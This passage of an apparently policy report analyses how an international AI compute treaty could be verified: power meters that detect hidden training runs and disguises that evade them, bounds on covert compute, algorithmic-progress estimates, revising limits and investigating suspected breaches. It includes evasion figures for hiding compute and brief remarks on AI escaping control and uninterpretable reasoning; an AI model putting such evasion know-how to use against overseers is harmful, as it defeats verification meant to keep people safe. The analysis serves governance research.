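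A 1% rate still means about three false alarms a day at each site. The team therefore combined the evidence from all the windows in a day and raised an alarm only when the total was strong enough. Waiting a day matters little when a forbidden run takes months. This method produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. At that rate, one such meter at each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would produce about one false alarm a week in total. The method still caught 87% of runs within a day under the most effective disguise the team tried. In a small experiment, that disguise also required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

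No one has yet tried this on a real data centre, and the team hasn't checked its model of inference against real measurements. Some innocent activity, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, draws power in a similar rhythm to training. Equipment that smooths a site's power use to help the electricity grid could also remove the signal, so the verifier might need a second meter closer to the chips. If a site is allowed to train small models, the software would detect that training too, but it couldn't determine how large a run was.

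### How much computing can a meter account for?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests using power meters to estimate how much computing a site did in total, and comparing that estimate with what the prover declared. This is difficult because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on what could stay hidden. Leaving out uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, it is:

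hidden share = declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

As an invented example, suppose that declared work takes up half of a chip's full capacity and that any operation may use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. The verifier has to accept energy use of 1.2 units per declared operation, because an honest prover might need that much. A cheat that needs only 0.8 can use the other 0.4 for hidden work, which could then take up 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 25%, of the chip's full capacity.

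Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip put the theoretical maximum for hidden work at 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. In a practical test, the team hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. The theoretical maximum fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions the team considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

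Even 5.9% is a lot of compute at a large site. If the same figure held for H100s, a site with 100,000 of them could hide up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, fifteen times MIRI's training limit. At that rate, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take at least six months.

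## Measuring how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

The capabilities a hidden training run could produce depend on the developer's methods as well as the FLOP used, and methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues assumed in MIRI's draft agreement that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. At the high end of that range, a fixed training limit would become outdated much sooner.

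### What the numbers mean

Suppose that in 2024 developers needed 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that scores 70% on some test, and that in 2026 a developer reaches 70% with 10²³. The compute efficiency gain is the old compute divided by the new, which is 10. The gain per year is:

yearly gain = (old compute ÷ new compute)^(1 ÷ years) = 10^(1/2) ≈ 3.2

Researchers write this rate of progress as 3.2× a year, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3.2 each year. It halves about every seven months. A developer who used 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 would get a model that would have needed about 10²⁵ FLOP with 2024 methods. This assumes that the gain is the same for larger training runs, but experiments suggest that it often isn't.

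This is usually called algorithmic progress, although by convention the term includes gains from better data. The example shows catch-up progress, in which later developers reach an existing capability with less compute. Other researchers want to know how much improved methods add to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That is harder to measure because it means comparing today's best models with models that nobody has trained, ones that use old methods and today's compute.

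### Tracking the cheapest model

The simplest way to measure catch-up progress is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) does this for models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten common benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines shows the compute needed falling 16× a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusted most shows about 60×.

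The lines for single levels give rates from 2× to about 30,000× a year. Some of them pass through only two or three models, so one wrong figure can change the result a lot. An early version of the analysis gave 200×, largely because the database listed the wrong compute for a couple of models.

An inefficient model can also distort a line. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Methods didn't improve that much in a week. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which a critic considered inefficient, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the median seems the better guide.

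Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute. But it takes more compute to run because it reasons at length before answering, so Alibaba had moved some of the compute from training to inference. Scher forecast a reduction of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2× and 200×.

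### Fitting a statistical model

Economists often estimate technical progress as the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most estimates of algorithmic progress work the same way. Researchers estimate how much of the rise in capability came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods.

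The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studies models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long initial run in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the data include 231 models, and the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year (range 1.8× to 6.3×), which people usually round to 3×. Over the whole period, Ho et al.'s estimate compounds to a gain of about 22,000×.

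The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. But some had better algorithms and data than others, and if they also had more compute, the statistics can't easily separate the two advantages. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI.

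Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to use newer models and a wider range of tests. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so:

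yearly gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of k is the weak point, because the team had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. The LLaMA 2 models alone give 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20×, and nobody knows why they differ. Including statistical error, the range is 1× to 50×. The central estimate rises to 9× if b is tracked among the models with the best methods for their compute rather than among the most capable models.

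As a check, Ho and colleagues also tracked the model trained with the least compute at each capability level. Their estimates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they considered the method unreliable because they had so little data. Scher objected that their main method relies on even fewer models, since it estimates k from only twelve. Both criticisms seem right. Still, results from both methods suggest that recent progress, as measured by benchmarks, has probably been faster than 3× a year.

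### Retraining old and new designs

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Researchers train an old design and a new one on the same data, with several amounts of compute, and measure how much each needs to reach the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare the LSTM with the transformer, which replaced it after 2017 and is now the basis of nearly all language models. The paper also tested smaller changes, such as different ways of representing word order.

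In small models, most of the changes saved little compute. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7×, but combining all the changes in one model saved only 7.9×. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for changes it had not tested, the team could explain a gain of less than 100×, compared with the 22,000× in the 2024 paper.

They could explain much more of it by assuming that some changes save a larger share of compute in larger runs. On that assumption, the first version of their paper estimated a gain of 2.23× a year from 2012 to 2023. A revision in November 2026 lowered this to 2.1× a year, or 3,360× over the whole period.

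*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the main new measurement from the second half of 2026. Patel and Han took a publicly known model design and a public training dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data gave a gain of 12× and better model designs gave 3.7×.

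Multiplying those two figures gives 44×. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 design and data with those from 2025, they found a gain of only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying separately measured gains overstates the combined gain.

Little other new evidence appeared in those months. In October, Tadepalli, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, relied on earlier estimates and found that they disagreed by a factor of ten. In late November, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed no estimate of the rate newer than the one in Ho's newsletter.

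### Why the estimates disagree

Ho's best guess in that newsletter is 10× a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. He bases this judgement on the whole literature and admits he might give different numbers on another day.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors (2024) | Statistical model of text prediction | About 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
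| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each level | 16× to 60× | 2× to 30,000× at single levels |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× to 2.23× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges aren't directly comparable because some are statistical intervals, while others show how the estimate changes with the data or the assumptions. The range for Gundlach and colleagues comes from converting their test of one uncertain assumption into yearly gains.

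Much of the disagreement is about which gains to count. The 2024 paper and both sets of experiments cover only pre-training, so they exclude the later gains from training models to reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these gains were equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning also made the models more expensive to run. Scher's figures include these gains, which is one reason they are so high.

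Catch-up progress can also be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from a finished model. The clearest case is distillation from a larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train. This gain of more than 30× is available only to a developer who already has BERT. A developer starting without it would have had to train BERT first, and so would have used slightly more compute in total than BERT alone required.

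Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. Scher kept them in because developers will use whatever models exist. Including distilled models is right for predicting how soon others could copy a dangerous model, but it understates the compute anyone would have needed to build the first one. The effect may be modest, since adding distilled models changed Ho and colleagues' estimate only from 6× to 5×. However, developers often don't say how they trained a model, so the data for the main estimate probably already included some distilled models.

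Better data could explain much of the rest. At 10× a year, methods would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have instead become much better at choosing and writing training text. His example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on huge amounts of artificial text about mathematics and code, and on multiple-choice questions like those in benchmarks. Meta's older Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes such questions.

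If he is right, part of the measured progress comes from training models on the kinds of questions in the tests. The progress is still real, because mathematics and code are useful and models apply some of what they learn to new tasks. But a model that matches an older one on benchmarks with a tenth of the compute may not match it on every task. A regulator worried about biological weapons would need to measure models' progress on biology tasks, where the rate could be higher or lower than the average.

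Patel and Han's experiment supports Millidge, but only at a small scale. They suspect that filtering out poor text helps small models more than large ones, since large runs need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the remaining text many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites a study that found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Patel and Han also didn't test artificial text or new sources of data, both of which leading developers use heavily.

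Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web pages, so their experiments can't show how much the choice of data matters. Their 2.1× is therefore mostly an estimate of the gains from better designs and better use of compute, and it is consistent with a higher figure for all progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The revision gives similar figures of 7.9 and 29. The advantage grows because the transformer's results improve faster as compute increases. The team describes each design with a curve:

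loss = 1.9 + A × (training compute)^(−α)

The 1.9 is the team's estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on the text they used. A and α differ between designs, with α at 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's compute advantage is therefore proportional to C^0.39, so it grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in C.

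Most later improvements to the transformer hardly changed α, so they save about the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. The other big exception was a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model. The old advice did little harm in small runs but wasted more and more compute as runs grew. By the revised estimate, correcting it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 in a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

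So developers may have gained much of their measured progress by using a few old ideas in ever larger runs. Using figures from the earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every seven months. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155×, doubling about every thirteen months. Most of that 155× would have come from the switch to the transformer. If this pattern continues, a cap on compute might also slow algorithmic progress.

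The effect could be larger than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a gain of 2× at any scale. Forethought cites gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in another. The sizes differ, but the gain grew with compute in both studies.

Scale-dependence also makes a single yearly rate hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts model each year without changing the design. Efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. It doesn't rise at all against an ordinary transformer, because the team assumes the mixture-of-experts model has a constant 2× advantage. Anyone who quotes a rate such as 3× a year should therefore specify the older design and the amount of compute.

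These estimates rely on a long extrapolation. In the first version, the largest transformer runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷, yet the paper extended the curves to 10²³, at least 100,000 times further. The revision stops at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. When the team changed the gap between the two values of α by 25% up or down, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The yearly gain varied less, from 1.8× to 2.6×, but that range holds only if the curves keep the same shape at scales where nobody has trained an LSTM. The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent much less time learning how to scale it.

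Ho points out that scale-dependence can't explain everything either, because models improved considerably in the year before his newsletter even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data is a more likely reason for that improvement.

Larger experiments would narrow the uncertainty, and some would be cheap. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, which are several generations old. One H100 at 40% utilisation could perform 10²¹ FLOP in about a month, a thousand times more than their largest runs used. An LSTM would take longer because it reads words one after another, which leaves much of the chip idle, and tuning it properly would take many runs. Even so, the experiments would cost a government a tiny fraction of what it would spend on inspecting data centres.

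## Revising the limits as algorithms improve

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP on the day a treaty starts, and that the treaty forbids runs above 10²⁴. Nobody can legally train the model, because the limit is a hundred times too low. If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year, the limit stops blocking the capability after:

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

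The table uses three rates of algorithmic progress from the range of estimates. The last column shows when sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unregistered, could train the model in one year at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly gain | Years until a run within the limit is enough | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.5 |

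These figures assume that progress continues at a constant rate despite the treaty. Progress might slow down because developers would have less to gain and no new frontier models to copy, or speed up if developers who can't use more compute put more effort into improving their methods. The 60× rate is probably too high for a capability that nobody has reached yet, since it describes how fast developers catch up with models that already exist. That rate fits better if the treaty starts after someone has trained the dangerous model.

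Algorithmic improvements made before the treaty takes effect also reduce the limit's margin. If negotiators choose the limit two years ahead and methods improve 10× a year, a hundredfold margin will be gone by the time the treaty starts.

### Who benefits from better methods

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that people who already have a lot of compute can reach greater capabilities. If methods become ten times as efficient, a university with 10²³ FLOP can train a model that used to take 10²⁴, and a company with 10²⁶ can train one that would have taken 10²⁷. The company will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and the university will reach it later.

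The access effect keeps increasing the number of developers a regime has to monitor. Even if everyone obeys the limit, the largest permitted runs produce stronger models each year because of the performance effect.

Without a treaty, the leading company's head start gives everyone else some warning. Governments can see what the largest models do and prepare before smaller developers catch up. A strict cap removes much of this warning. If every legal developer has to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, they will all approach a dangerous capability at about the same time, and a covert project that ignores the cap may reach it first.

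Open models, which anyone can download, suggest how long the warning lasts today. Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones, and a critic of Plan A estimated that the United States leads China by about eight months. If open models lag by about as much, a capability that one company has in January could be available to everyone by September. But the lag doesn't depend only on better methods, because Chinese developers have also bought more chips and learned from American models. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argued that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too. The lag might therefore be longer under a treaty that halted progress in the most advanced models.

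### Lowering the limit on a schedule

Members could agree in advance to lower the limit each year by the expected rate of progress. To keep the hundredfold margin in the example, the limit would have to fall like this:

| Yearly gain | Limit after two years (FLOP) | Limit after five years (FLOP) | Time for one H100 to reach the five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 months |
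| 10× | 10²² | 10¹⁹ | 7 hours |
| 60× | 3 × 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 3 seconds |

If algorithms improve 3× a year and the limit is lowered to match, inspectors would have to worry about single chips by the fifth year. At 10× a year, after only two years, one H100 could exceed the limit by running for about ten months. A schedule of falling limits therefore works only while inspectors can find the clusters that matter, and small clusters are the hardest for them to find. The schedule also forbids a larger amount of harmless work each year.

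Nobody knows in advance how fast the limit should fall. If members lower it by 3× a year while methods improve by 10× a year, the margin lasts 3.8 years, compared with 2 under a fixed limit. A schedule that is too slow is still useful, but it could make governments think they are safer than they are.

An automatic schedule at least avoids renegotiating the limits each year. The MIRI draft lets members change the limits as needed, but the EU's failure to update its threshold shows how easily officials can leave an old number in place. The Montreal Protocol's approach is a compromise, since its members can tighten existing limits by a vote that binds all of them. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto over such a vote.

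Lower limits also mean more runs to review. Epoch AI projects that, without a cap, the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. It warns that even this threshold could become hard to administer.

### Letting tests decide

Members could instead wait for evidence that small models are becoming dangerous. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars by MIRI's estimate, so an international laboratory could regularly train a model at the limit with the best known methods and test it for the capabilities that governments fear, rather than relying on an average rate of progress. This would cost little compared with inspecting data centres.

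Once the laboratory has trained a dangerous model within the limit, other developers with the same methods can do so too, so the result would come too late to serve as a warning. To get one earlier, the laboratory would have to train models above the limit. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, a model trained with ten times the permitted compute shows roughly what developers will be able to do within the limit a year later. At 3× a year, it gives about two years' warning. But the regime would be building models that it forbids everyone else to build, and it would have to guard both the models and the training methods.

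The results would also be hard to trust, because a government that wanted a higher limit could keep its best methods from the laboratory.

### Restricting research and publication

A government could slow algorithmic progress by making it illegal to share new methods. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants only researchers with security clearances to see advanced AI methods. The commenter would make disclosing these methods a serious crime, as it is for nuclear weapons designs, and would permanently station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. The commenter worries that a limit on large data centres won't help if someone publishes a method so efficient that it needs only modest hardware. Open publication has produced much of the progress so far, including the transformer, which Google described in a public paper.

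A supporter of the plan replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's dangers and developers' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if officials from both countries watched all the research, both governments would learn about any extremely efficient method and could each use it in secret. The commenter accepted that this would be very dangerous and defended the restrictions mainly as a way to gain time.

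The MIRI draft would go further and restrict the research itself. This would be much harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because a new method may begin as a few lines of code or a conversation. Officials would also face unclear cases. For example, a company might clean up its training text to make a model more polite and find that the model has also become better at mathematics. Safety research may improve AI capabilities too, so a strict ban could delay the safety work that the treaty is supposed to allow time for.

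Plan A would do almost the opposite by making research public. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, explains this "total research transparency". Anyone could see the same training code and designs as a company's own researchers, and run the same experiments. Governments would then ban methods they considered dangerous. Rival companies' researchers could notice violations, so officials wouldn't have to anticipate every loophole when they wrote the rules.

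If companies had to publish their methods, they would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead. The METR employee expects governments to settle for something weaker that relies on outside auditors. Covert projects would also get the published methods. Plan A predicts that fewer new methods will appear, because companies will spend less on research if competitors get the results. That seems doubtful, since companies and universities made many earlier advances and published them.

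### Allowing only methods that predate the treaty

MIRI proposes an approved list for monitored runs that would contain only algorithms that existed before the agreement. The list is easier to check than a research ban, because the developer has to show inspectors its code anyway. The list also makes the limit more meaningful. If methods and data really stopped improving, researchers could predict much better what a given amount of compute would produce.

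But developers would lose harmless improvements, including ones that save electricity or make a model easier to control. Inspectors would have to decide when a change to old code counts as a new algorithm. They would need a similar rule for data, which may account for much of the recent progress.

The main weakness is that nobody monitors runs below 10²² FLOP. In the example, illegal methods would have to become 10,000 times as efficient before one of those runs could produce the dangerous model. That would take 8.4 years if efficiency tripled each year, or 4 years if it grew tenfold each year. Illegal research would probably be slower than open research is now, so the list could delay the model by several years. A covert cluster that does larger runs would need much smaller efficiency gains to produce it.

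### Using the delay to build defences

Governments can also accept that the limit will eventually fail and use the time before then to prepare. Pilz, Heim and Brown favour using the leading developers' head start to prepare. If AI might help someone make a biological weapon, governments can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers' orders, and can stockpile protective equipment. If AI might help hackers, governments can repair old software. These measures cost money, but members have little need to check one another, because a country that prepares protects itself whatever the others do.

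Some defences may need AI systems more capable than the limit allows, so members would have to make exceptions for them. More seriously, nobody knows of a reliable defence against a superintelligence that escapes human control. The useful preparation for that danger is alignment research, which may take longer than the delay lasts. Preparing defences is therefore a good reason to accept a temporary limit on models that might help criminals, but it doesn't solve the problem of losing control, which worries MIRI most.

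### Does a cap on compute slow research by itself?

Researchers need compute to test new methods. If they need a lot of it, the limit will slow algorithmic progress and so last longer than the example suggests.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Where the original paper for an improvement gave enough information, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the chips that ran them. About half of the improvements would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and about half would have been possible with eight H100s. The largest cluster that MIRI's proposal would leave unregistered has 16 H100s and could perform 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in four days.

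A quarter of the algorithmic improvements took almost no FLOP to develop. Many of these did the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers didn't have to train a model to check that the results were as good. Some still needed many chips for a short time. For example, developing ZeRO, a method for dividing a training run among chips, required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow research in rival countries much. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the true compute requirements may have been higher. But these researchers had plenty of compute, and those with less usually find ways to use less.

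The compute used for each improvement was also rising by about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap might have more effect. But the trend shows only how much compute researchers used, and they may have used more because they had more.

The study also counts minor and major improvements equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains to a few changes that help more in larger runs. The transformer shows how both findings can be true. Its inventors' experiments used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in less than two hours. But according to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, its advantage over the older LSTM is nearly six times as large at 10²⁶ FLOP as at 10²⁴. A cap would therefore have allowed the transformer's invention but denied developers much of its benefit.

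If efficiency doubled only every thirteen months, as Forethought calculated for runs of a fixed size, the limit's hundredfold margin would last about seven years instead of four. However, that calculation was for runs far below the limit and mostly reflects a single past change.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a larger effect. They study METR's "time horizon", the time a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. They find that if OpenAI's compute growth slows as the company projects, systems able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests.

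The historical data support this only weakly. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, as the model predicts, but the same pattern would appear if something else had driven most of the improvement. Whitfill and colleagues call their own experimental evidence limited. Overall, a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it.

The effect of a cap also depends on what it covers. According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. A limit on the size of each run would leave most of the other research untouched, while a limit on total chips would force companies to choose between running experiments and serving customers. Kokotajlo has suggested a rule reserving 80% of a company's compute for customers and leaving 20% for research. Inspectors would then have to distinguish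 research from customers' work, which may be harder than distinguishing training from inference.

### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research could make algorithms improve much faster. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If automated researchers compressed ten years of progress at today's 3× rate into one year, the limit in the example would stop blocking the capability after five months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if each generation of AI systems designed a better one, with no new chips, measures based on computing power would quickly become outdated.

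Whether this can happen depends on the same question about experiments. Thousands of AI researchers could have ideas faster than their company's chips could test them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could produce runaway progress. The model by Whitfill and colleagues can't answer the question, because its assumptions rule out such progress.

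Barnett's figures are some reason to worry, since automated researchers could start with the many improvements that need little compute. They might also choose experiments better and stop failing ones sooner. However, some of the largest gains appear only in runs that the cap forbids, which is a reason to expect the cap to help.

Automation also makes research restrictions harder to check. At present, an illegal research project needs skilled people, who could report it to inspectors. If a model that anyone can download could do their work, a few loyal technicians might be enough to run the project. MIRI gives the spread of such models as a reason for setting its limits below the frontier. Since people could keep using existing models, the MIRI draft would work much better if it took effect before any model could do AI research unaided. A limit on total chips would provide some protection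 after that, because automated researchers need chips to run on as well as for their experiments.

### The dispute over stockpiled compute

Plan A would restrict new methods while members built many more chips. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. The world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times (5²) as fast as without the deal. In 2040 it would be about 600 times (5⁴) as fast, so a year of progress would take less than a day.

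Dangerous algorithmic methods would also accumulate as companies published them despite government bans. A state that left the agreement could then use all of them at once, and more countries would have enough compute to try.

The figure of 600 is probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that extra chips don't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. But even at a tenth of that figure, a year's progress would take six days, leaving governments very little time to react.

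To address this problem, the AI Futures Project's plan would let each side destroy the other's new data centres. American data centres might be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending coded permission. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly. By then, chip factories and robots might make up most of both economies.

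China would have another reason to hesitate. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage where the other can't destroy them. China has 8% of this stored compute and the United States has 80%. If both sides destroyed everything they could reach, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

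How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race can't be much worse. But if the risk without the plan were only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, in which governments stop building chips and data centres and let methods improve slowly. This would leave less unused compute that a state could suddenly use to race. But covert projects would benefit from each new method, and they wouldn't fall behind in compute as they would under Plan A. Davidson suggests favouring methods that help only in very large runs, and designing software to run badly on the kinds of chips covert projects have.

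Progress through better methods instead of more compute also poses a safety risk. With more compute, developers can use large models that reason in ordinary words, which people can read. Better methods may lead sooner to smaller models that reason in strings of numbers that nobody can interpret.

Davidson's main argument for starting with better methods is that doing so keeps more options open. Governments could allow more data centres later if the first approach went badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. The argument is persuasive about chips but incomplete about methods, because nobody can take back a method once it has spread, and each one reduces the compute that a covert project needs.

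## Investigating and answering a suspected breach

Better algorithms also leave members less time to investigate when something looks wrong. An invented case shows how an investigation might go.

Suppose a network tap at a declared data centre has recorded six hours of outgoing traffic. The verifier holds cryptographic commitments to that traffic and asks the owner for the original data, so that trusted machines can check it. The owner replies that a storage failure destroyed the data. At 100 gigabits a second, six hours of traffic could amount to 270 terabytes. It may have been customers' videos, but it may also have been training data for a hidden site or copies of a forbidden model.

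### Fault or cheating?

The gap proves that the owner failed to keep a record, but not why. Disks fail even in data centres that follow the rules, and an owner who was breaking the rules would also blame a failed disk.

Suppose that 10% of compliant data centres lose records like this in a given year, and that a cheating one has an 80% chance of doing so. A government that had put the chance of cheating at 5% should now put it at:

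0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

A government that already thought cheating was 50% likely should now think it 89% likely. The other government, reasoning just as correctly from the same evidence, should still think an accident is more likely.

A second warning sign, such as unexplained power use, would raise the first government's estimate to 77% if it were as reliable as the first sign and independent of it. But a power cut might have both damaged the disks and disturbed the meter, in which case the second sign would add very little evidence.

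The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, faced this problem in Iran. In 2003 its inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium there. Iran said it had never made any and blamed contaminated centrifuge parts from abroad. The agency needed about two years, and parts from Pakistan for comparison, to conclude that most of the particles probably did come from imported parts. But Iran had also hidden other nuclear work for 18 years, so an innocent explanation for the particles didn't clear it of other breaches.

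Members can ruin an agreement by being too lenient or too severe about such mismatches. If they accept every story about a failed disk, cheats will keep using that excuse, and compliant members will stop believing that the checks protect them. But owners will hide real faults if every failure is punished, and honest governments may decide that membership is too dangerous. Members could agree beforehand how many unexplained failures a site may have and what extra access its owner must give after that. A cheat would try to stay just within the allowance, so the allowance must be too small for any useful forbidden work; six hours of traffic would be far too much.

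### From recheck to finding

In the first stage, engineers would recheck the technical evidence. They could examine the broken disks, test the tap and compare its recording with a second tap's. The owner could slow them down by sending the disks away for repair or by insisting that the verifier's equipment was at fault.

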